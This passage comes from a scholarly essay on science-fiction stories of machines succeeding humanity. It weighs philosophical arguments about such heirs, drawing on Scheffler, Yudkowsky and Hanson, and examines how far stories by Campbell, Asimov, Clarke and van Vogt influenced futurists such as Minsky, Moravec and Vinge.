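How we judge an heir depends on which of these reasons we accept. Someone who counts happy lives doesn't mind what kind of being lives them, and would be pleased with a planet full of contented dogs. By that measure, the globes on Neptune would do badly, since they would rather stop. AC would do badly too, at least until it made the light, because trillions of trillions of lives had become one. But if humanity has final value, a pleasant heir doesn't sustain it, because the heir's welfare doesn't keep humanity in existence.

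In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler takes a different approach to attachment. He asks readers to suppose that they will live out their full lives, but that everyone else will die thirty days after them. In another version, people can no longer have children. Nobody's life is shortened in the second case, yet Scheffler expects that many activities would come to seem pointless. Medical research that might take a century is the obvious example, but he thinks much else would also seem less worthwhile. If he is right, much of what we value now depends on other people living after us.

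Scheffler's argument raises the awkward question of whether those who survive us have to be people. Mogensen points out that billions of us will die, often horribly, even if humanity never goes extinct, and that these deaths seem to differ from extinction because others will survive the dead. A machine heir might be enough for some purposes. A cancer researcher would get little comfort from such a successor, but an astronomer might happily leave her records to anyone curious enough to read them. The last man in "Though Dreamers Die" saves his largest project by leaving it to machine heirs.

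The best defense of the argument is that "humanity" may cover more than a species. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophy paper on what the word refers to, suggests that few people, when pressed, think it just means all living humans. It seems more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members. The paper also notes that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival would consist of.

A club can outlive all its founders and change most of its rules while remaining the same club. If humanity is like that, a line of heirs who each learned from the last could belong to it. The Lopers and Frost have a good claim to belong, and Andrew in "The Bicentennial Man" asked to be recognized as human and was. It is harder to see how Zero's people could belong, since they have never heard of humanity.

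This reply works fairly well, but it defends its conclusion by denying that humanity was replaced. If the heir is plainly something other than humanity, I don't think the attachment objection has an answer. The replacement would be a loss even if the heir were admirable, just as an old man's death is a loss even if his children turn out well. People might still be able to accept that loss.

### Where the heir's values come from

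Characters need motives, so writers tend to give their machines human ones without explaining where those motives came from. F-2 is loyal, AC cares about the stars, and Frost is curious because of a solar flare. Asimov explains more than most, because his engineers build in the Three Laws, but he never shows an engineer putting the difficult idea of "harm" into a brain.

The heirs had human makers, teachers or ancestors, so a defender can reasonably argue that they probably picked up some human values, though having some of them may not be enough.

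Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". His reason is that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one can ruin the rest. He imagines three minds that each have nearly everything:

- One lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
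- One wants the feeling of discovery, love or helping a friend, but doesn't mind whether anything real lies behind the feeling.
- One makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. (Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this is possible.)

It is natural to reply that any intelligent mind would get bored, since trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky's answer is that exploring is useful only up to a point. Suppose a machine has 10,000 days to fill. Each new activity is worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and is just as good the thousandth time. The machine tries *n* activities, one a day, and then repeats the best. The best of *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the machine can expect a total of

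*n*/2 + (10,000 − *n*) × *n*/(*n* + 1)

This is highest when *n* is about 140. The machine therefore explores for 140 days and does the same thing for the other 9,860. With a million days, it would explore for only about 1,400. A longer future makes the machine more repetitive, even though its reasoning is sound.

Yudkowsky would allow values to change. He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, and he thinks success would look like this. But he argues that changing for the better requires a standard of what is better, and that this standard exists only in human brains. Stapledon and Bernal could probably have accepted much of this.

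In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson responds to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that training a mind tells us little about what it will want once its circumstances change. Hanson thinks this style of argument proves too much, because it would also apply to any descendants changed by culture or natural selection, including biological ones. He suspects that joy is common, that a mind's history allows some predictions, and that people would have a long time to respond to what their successors did. Some say machines would change faster, but he replies that human culture changes quickly too.

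A reply beneath Hanson's post compares values to the design of an engine. Knowledgeable engineers can improve an engine by altering it, but random changes to the blueprint will stop it working. On that view, descendants can change a great deal and still keep what matters, provided that somebody who cares about it makes the changes.

Human history gives Hanson some support, because people's values have changed enormously without their lives becoming worthless. But all those changes happened in people with the same kind of brain and the same long childhood. That makes it easier to believe that human values survive in the Lopers, who start out as particular people, than in the machines that Kenlin ordered. It is plausible that an heir carries human values if it grows out of humanity or grows up with it, but for a machine built from scratch, this is mostly an assumption in the stories.

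### The last generation

People can have reason to complain about being replaced even if their heir did nothing wrong. The parents in *Childhood's End* lose their children without any say, and the curious machine in "Twilight" is Kenlin's idea, not the dying people's. Roal does give F-2 his blessing, but by then he is one of two people left alive and has no alternative, so his agreement doesn't show much.

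The Lopers come closest to real consent, because each person who goes to Jupiter decides for himself. But together the departures leave five thousand people in Geneva without a real society, and those people might answer Fowler's invitation by saying that they never agreed to live in an empty world. Sýkora thinks *City* should have been called "Desertion", after the tale that opens its main theme, and that title would also fit what happened to the people who stayed.

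The best reply is that nobody is obliged to keep other people company forever. Villages empty as the young move away, which is hard on the old, but we don't usually say each young person has wronged them. And people who are never born can't complain about not existing. So machines might replace humanity without wronging anyone if it happened slowly, through people choosing to have fewer children.

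Clarke's 1968 essay allows a rough calculation. He thought that the future might need no more than a million people, at a time when the world had more than three billion. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the population would reach a million in about twelve generations. At Clarke's rate of four generations a century, that is 300 years, and nobody has to die early. (Clarke also jokes that the machines might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hopes it won't come to that.)

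Going from a million people to none is different, because some generation has to be the last. Its members would need to know what was happening, be free to refuse, and have someone to care for them in old age. Considerate machines could provide that care, but they could do less about Scheffler's worry that even people who had agreed to be last might find their work had lost its point. A willing last generation may therefore be worse off even if it has no complaint against anyone.

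### What a story can show

A good story can show that two things we had treated as one are separate. The dogs in *City* forget humanity but keep its values. Although they are fictional, they show that an heir could do both, provided that the case makes sense. Readers can also use stories to test a principle against their own reactions. "With Folded Hands", for example, challenges the principle that only contentment matters.

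We can't learn from these stories how likely any of this is. Campbell made his white globe murderous and his golden sphere gentle, and he could have reversed them by changing a few sentences. The links between routes and results in the table have the same weakness. They reflect what fourteen sets of characters needed to seem believable, so they are evidence about writers and readers.

Clarke wrote in the introduction to *Profiles of the Future* that almost all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of science fiction. But he also supposed, as Arsov quotes him, that no more than one reader in a hundred would be a reliable prophet. On those figures, we should still be fairly sure that a forecaster who grew up on these stories is wrong.

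Fiction also favours heirs that are interesting to read about. If Yudkowsky is right, many possible successors would do one thing forever, or do everything without anyone being conscious of it, and there would be little story to tell about them. The heirs in published stories are the ones with something to say to each other. Only one row of the table has "Nothing" under what the heir keeps, and even in that story Anderson gave Zero a mate to miss on a beautiful morning.

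## What readers who became futurists took from these stories

Several of the best-known forecasters of machine intelligence grew up reading science fiction from the same period as the heir stories. Some of them came to expect that machines would take humanity's place, and a few looked forward to it. They may have got the idea from the fiction, but their reading alone does not show that they did.

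The evidence comes in four kinds, from strongest to weakest:

1. A reader names a story and says what it did.
2. A reader names an author but no particular story.
3. A reader knew the author.
4. Somebody else notices that a reader's ideas resemble a story.

A resemblance between a story and a later forecast is, by itself, very little evidence of influence. Bernal described compound minds in 1929, so a forecaster who writes about them may have taken the idea from him, from Clarke, or from someone who had read either of them, or may have thought of it independently. Friendship with an author is only slightly better evidence, since the forecaster may have influenced the author.

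### Marvin Minsky

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who helped found the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, was fourteen when Asimov's "Runaround" appeared in *Astounding* in March 1942. Shortly after Asimov died in April 1992, Minsky told *The New York Times* that he had never stopped thinking about how minds might work since the story appeared.

In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury has orders to fetch selenium from a pool. The pool is dangerous, so the robot runs in circles at the distance where its order to approach balances its need to avoid the danger. The story shows how a mind with sensible rules can get stuck, and no one in it inherits anything.

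Minsky remained interested in that problem for fifty years. In a note on chapters cut from *The Turing Option*, his novel with Harry Harrison, Minsky (1992) explains that they deal with a problem Asimov had explored: how to keep a robot or a person from going insane. He hoped to use them in another book and thought the only right title was "Robopsychology", Asimov's word for Susan Calvin's profession. He had wanted to show Asimov the drafts, but Asimov was too ill.

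Minsky came to believe in machine heirs. In his 1994 article "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", he answered that they would, but that they would be our children. He could hardly have got that idea from Asimov's story "Runaround".

Minsky gave a broader account in a Web of Stories recording in January 2011, when he was eighty-three. In *Reading HG Wells as a child*, he traces an element of much of his work to the science fiction he read as a child, naming Wells and Verne first. In the next part, *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, he says that Asimov and Heinlein renewed his interest around 1940, just as he was running out of classics. He read little besides science fiction and science. Ordinary novels all seemed the same to him, because in each one some not very interesting people make a mistake and then either sort it out or get killed.

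Minsky also knew the authors. Asimov lived nearby, and Clarke lodged for a time on the third floor of Minsky's house. But much of the documented influence went from Minsky to the fiction. He advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000* describes him helping to work out what a computer that could speak intelligently would look like. In a tribute, David Stork, who knew Minsky and wrote a book about HAL, recalls that Kubrick asked Minsky countless questions about what computers might be able to do by 2001.

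*Discover* credits Minsky with influencing Asimov as well, but that can only apply to Asimov's later work, since Minsky was about thirteen when the robot stories began. Asimov doesn't seem to have wanted much technical help, either. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026), a revised account of a 1993 visit, Minsky recalls that Asimov would not come to see the robots at MIT.

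The literary scholar Dillon reports in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022) that Clarke's space elevator once inspired Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

### I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, published the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. F-1 and its successors do this in "The Last Evolution".

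In the paper, Good says that people seldom make his point outside science fiction, and that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." So he knew the idea was already in the fiction, but he names no story or author. That makes his remark weaker evidence of influence than anything on the list except a resemblance. He might have read Campbell or picked the idea up in conversation. He too advised Kubrick on *2001*, but the film appeared three years after the paper.

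Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects humans to merge with their machines, says in the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he began reading the Tom Swift Jr. books in 1956, when he was eight. Tom, a young inventor, gets into terrible trouble in every volume, goes to his laboratory, and thinks of a way out. Kurzweil took from this that the right idea could overcome almost any difficulty.

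Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe until the whole of it wakes up, which sounds a good deal like "The Last Question". But the childhood reading he gives so much credit to is about a clever boy who saves everybody, and machines don't succeed humans in it.

### Hans Moravec

Hans Moravec, a roboticist born in 1948, came closer than any other forecaster to writing an heir story as non-fiction. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), an essay that *Analog* printed in 1979, he predicted that humans in space would be unable to keep up with their machines, and that in the end "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe."

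Hans Moravec thought that being succeeded by machines might not be as bad as it sounds, because they could take along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes. People could also transfer their minds to computers and share memories, until a community mind gradually replaced individuality. He hoped that whales, elephants and perhaps giant squid would join.

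Moravec's ideas have parallels in the fiction. He calls the human part of a space society a "parasitic drag", and Roal in "The Last Evolution" calls humans parasites. People lose their separate identities in Moravec's future, as they do in "The Last Question". His machines could rebuild humans from stored information if there were ever a reason to, as the Central Computer does in Diaspar.

The essay's long list of references includes films about octopuses, which may be where he got the squid, and two books on dolphins by John Lilly, but no fiction. This is only weak evidence against the stories' influence, because few people would cite a novel they had read as a child in an essay about computing power.

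In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from the early 1990s, Blair asked Moravec whether science fiction writers had influenced him. Moravec answered that when he was about ten, his mother accepted an offer of three free books from the Science Fiction Book Club. He didn't know any of the authors, so he picked the books that looked thickest in the illustration. They were *Childhood's End*, a van Vogt trilogy that included *The World of Null-A*, and an *Astounding* anthology. He reread them at least six or seven times.

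Moravec gives the most credit to *The World of Null-A*, though he didn't think it was a very good story. In that novel, a giant thinking machine runs the games that decide people's place in society. Moravec found the machine the most real thing in the book and identified with it, and the idea of creating an intelligent machine stayed with him. As a child, he had also been very disappointed to realise that he was not a robot himself. He says only that Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein all had "a wonderful effect", although Clarke's *Childhood's End* is the obvious candidate for the source of the community mind.

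The story that Moravec says affected him most is about something like a guardian machine, and it made him want to build one. He doesn't say that any story persuaded him that machines ought to succeed us or that they would treat us well.

When Blair suggested that the space elevator in Moravec's forthcoming book came from Clarke, Moravec laughed and said that he had thought of it first, and that Clarke's novel *The Fountains of Paradise* cites his paper in a technical section at the back. He then gave most of the credit to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had suggested the idea and left him to work out the mathematics. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he says that the novelist Greg Egan develops in fiction the same consequences that thinking about conscious robots had forced on him. A critic who noticed either resemblance could easily have assumed, wrongly, that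 Moravec took the idea from the novelist.

### A rejection letter

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, owed something important to a rejection letter from John Campbell. In 1966 *Analog* printed Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee who becomes brilliant through a link to a computer. The obvious sequel was about the first human with the same advantage. When Vinge tried something similar, Campbell began his rejection letter by telling him that he couldn't write this story, and went on, "Neither can anyone else."

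Vinge describes the letter in a note to the story in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). Campbell argued that an author can't show the thoughts of a character far cleverer than himself. Vinge decided that forecasters have the same problem. In a sentence that Blair quotes, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a place where extrapolation breaks down", which he called a singularity.

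The objection was slightly odd coming from Campbell, who had made F-2 the narrator of "The Last Evolution". F-2 mostly avoids the difficulty by reporting what the machines did and saying little about what it was like to think of those things. Perhaps Campbell had learned the limits of this technique by using it.

The letter is good evidence because Vinge describes a particular event and what he learned from it. But he published the account some twenty years after the event, and he might have reached the same conclusion without Campbell, since any writer who seriously attempted that sequel would soon have run into the difficulty.

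Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in "Value is Fragile" that most possible machine futures would be worthless, read Vinge's note as a teenager. He has said that when he read it, he knew what he would do with his life, and he opened his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" with a passage from it. Yudkowsky, who was born eight years after Campbell died, thus encountered Campbell's letter second-hand, through the note. He has also named a major influence from when he was nine, *A Step Farther Out*, a nonfiction collection of optimistic essays about technology by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle.

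In a 1999 interview with Salon, Vinge said that the people building new technology had absorbed science fiction's habit of inventing scenarios. When he started writing in the early 1960s, he said, it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for twenty or thirty years. By the 1990s he found it hard to keep up, partly because those people had picked up the habit. On this account, they learned from the genre a way of thinking about the future that could lead to almost any conclusion.

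### Asking scientists what they read

Michael Schrage names three more readers in the Los Angeles Times' *Isaac Asimov*, a column he wrote in the week of Asimov's death:

- Joseph Engelberger, who founded the robotics company Unimation, credited Asimov's robot stories for his intellectual inspiration.
- Danny Hillis, who designed supercomputers, grew up devouring Asimov's fiction.
- J. Doyne Farmer, a pioneer of artificial life, had been "tantalized" since childhood by "The Last Question".

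Farmer is the most interesting of these futurists because he names a story in which machines truly are humanity's heirs. Around 1990 he and Aletta Belin wrote that humans might be the first creatures to make their own successors, who could turn out cold and malevolent or glorious and wise, depending on how well we made them. But Schrage presents the story as a hypothesis about how life in the universe begins, so its last line may have interested Farmer more than the merger did. The testimony is also second-hand and dates from the week of the writer's death, when people tend to be generous about a writer's influence.

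Famous readers are a poor sample in any case, since we hear about them because they became famous. Two small studies asked less well-known scientists. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They call it a pilot study, and they combine the interviews with evidence that other people had already published. They found six areas in which literature plays a part:

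| Area | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team want a cooler interface |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to be a real Susan Calvin |
| Community | A research centre has communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Explaining research | *The Terminator* serves as an example of what the science is not like |
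| Ethics | *Madame Bovary* helped one researcher become more aware of ethical questions |
| Imagining future societies | Banks's Culture novels offer a model of a possible future |

The researcher who wanted to be Susan Calvin comes closest here to Minsky's testimony, crediting the robot stories with starting a career in cognitive robotics. But this is only one person in twenty, and Dillon warns that claims of direct influence are very rare and often prove shaky. Another researcher, who works on machines that respond to emotion, got more help from Agatha Christie.

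The communal areas, named after science fiction authors, can lead people to those authors' work whether or not they read it as children. One researcher took the names as a sign that she ought to read the authors, and in that laboratory, at least, some people read Asimov because they work in AI.

*Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, which Fleischmann and Templeton presented in 2009, draws on interviews with fourteen people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center about how they chose their careers. The two researchers coded the transcripts separately, compared their lists, and arrived at ten groups of factors, including science fiction, the space program, school, family, the job market and luck. Interviewees said that science fiction had kept them interested, or that it might be many people's first experience of real science. They mentioned Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and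 *Star Trek*.

Neither study measures how strong the influence was. Fleischmann and Templeton say that fourteen interviews can't establish how likely science fiction is to affect anybody, and that asking about childhood influences is "highly speculative".

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge surveyed a larger group for *Dimensions of Science Fiction* (1986). He asked almost six hundred people at the 1978 World Science Fiction Convention which authors and kinds of story they liked. Their tastes fell into clusters, and those who liked fiction based on the physical sciences also tended to like factual writing about science. The survey helps show who reads Asimov and Clarke, but it did not measure how the reading affects them, and people at a convention already love science fiction.

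### The stories in 2025 and 2026

The founders of today's technology companies tend to name other books. Nautilus lists Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* for Bill Gates, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* for Sergey Brin, and Banks's Culture series for Jeff Bezos. Elon Musk named three SpaceX landing drones after Banks's starships. In the Culture novels, enormously intelligent machines called Minds look after a comfortable human society, so these are guardian stories, though much more cheerful than Williamson's.

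Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also drew on Banks in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which takes its title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about machines that watch over people. His January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*. Neither that title nor that opening draws on Campbell, Simak or Williamson, and developers today seem more likely to mention machine guardians than machine heirs.

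"The Last Evolution" got a little attention in June 2026. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026) picks out Roal's remark about parasites and his claim that a machine can leap ahead overnight, and observes that the story's closing praise of machines reads differently now. The short post leaves out that the machines tried to save the people and that F-2 promised to carry on their dreams. Without those details, the story sounds more like the winners boasting. The post notes a resemblance ninety-four years after the story was published, but gives no reason to think that anyone building AI had read Campbell.

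Moravec's forecasts have attracted new interest too. Gwern (2026) used two language models to help prepare *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* when a journalist secured an interview in April with Moravec, who had been publicly silent for almost two decades. The questions cover his calculations of computing power, whether he still thinks machines replacing humans is the best thing we could hope for, and what he hopes the machines would carry forward from us, but none is about van Vogt or Clarke.

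### Did the stories cause anything?

Suppose that everybody quoted here is sincere. The stories might still have made little difference, for three reasons.

Minsky seems to have misremembered a story he attributed to Wells. He recalls an electrical accident that turns a man into his own mirror image, and thinks the man then fell ill from eating the wrong kind of protein. Wells did write about a reversed man, in "The Plattner Story" (1896), but a chemical explosion reverses him and his diet plays no part in the plot. The electrical accident and the food that fails to nourish him come from "Technical Error", which Clarke published in 1946, when Minsky was nineteen. Minsky apparently came to remember a story by Clarke, his former lodger, as a Wells story from his own childhood.

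If anything, this shows how much science fiction Minsky had absorbed, but his claims about which author did what, and when, need checking. His remark about "Runaround" is more reliable because he dates the story correctly, although he made the remark fifty years afterwards.

What people remember also depends on what they are asked. Moravec mentioned three books when Blair asked him about science fiction. In *Superhumanism* (1995), the journalist Platt asked him more generally why he cared so much about going beyond the human. Moravec offered that his mother had breast-fed him, that he was her first-born, and, with a laugh, that something might have set his endorphins wrong early in life, but he didn't mention a book. Historians can avoid some of this problem by using papers from the time, as *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) does for the AI founder Herbert Simon,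 using his archive at Carnegie Mellon.

Another possibility is that children who like robots also like robot stories. In a hypothetical group of a thousand children, a hundred love science. Eighty of those hundred read science fiction, as do a hundred of the other nine hundred. A quarter of the science lovers later become roboticists, regardless of what they read, and none of the other children do. Twenty of the 180 readers and five of the 820 non-readers therefore become roboticists, so a reader is about eighteen times as likely to become one. Of the twenty-five roboticists, four in five grew up on science fiction, and many of them will sincerely give it some credit, even though it had no effect on their careers in this example.

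When Moravec was four, his father helped him build a little wooden man that danced when he turned a crank. Moravec told Platt how exciting it was that a few parts could seem to have a life of their own. He built his first robot at ten, around the time the book club's books arrived. The books therefore can't have started his interest in artificial life, though they may have turned it from moving figures towards thinking ones.

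On the other hand, he chose the books by their thickness. If he picked *The World of Null-A* for its size and then couldn't forget its thinking machine, the novel is more likely to have influenced him than if he had picked it because of the machine. However, his mother chose the science fiction club, and she may have known what he liked.

The third difficulty is that stories of revolt were just as easy to find. Minsky loved Wells, whose Martians come to take the Earth by force. The researchers Dillon interviewed talked about *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, and some used them to explain what their work was not like. If people can know a revolt story well and reject its view of machines, they can presumably do the same with an heir story. A reader who adopts the view of one story and not the other must have some further reason, and that reason may explain most of why the reader holds that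 view.

Yudkowsky is a good example because he held two opposing views, both after reading Vinge. In his teens and early twenties he expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right thing to do, and he later concluded that it would not.

The evidence therefore best supports a fairly modest claim. Minsky took from "Runaround" a puzzle about minds that get stuck, Vinge took from Campbell's letter a puzzle about minds he couldn't imagine, and Moravec found in van Vogt's computer something he wanted to build. All three were probably already moving toward these interests, and none of them says a story convinced him that humanity's successors would be kind.

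To go further, somebody would have to record what children read, and what they thought of it, before anyone knew what they would become. Even then, the results might be mixed. Moravec read *Childhood's End* at about ten, reread it at least half a dozen times, and grew up to look forward to a community mind. Walton first read it when she was only a little older, and she still finds the ending horrifying.
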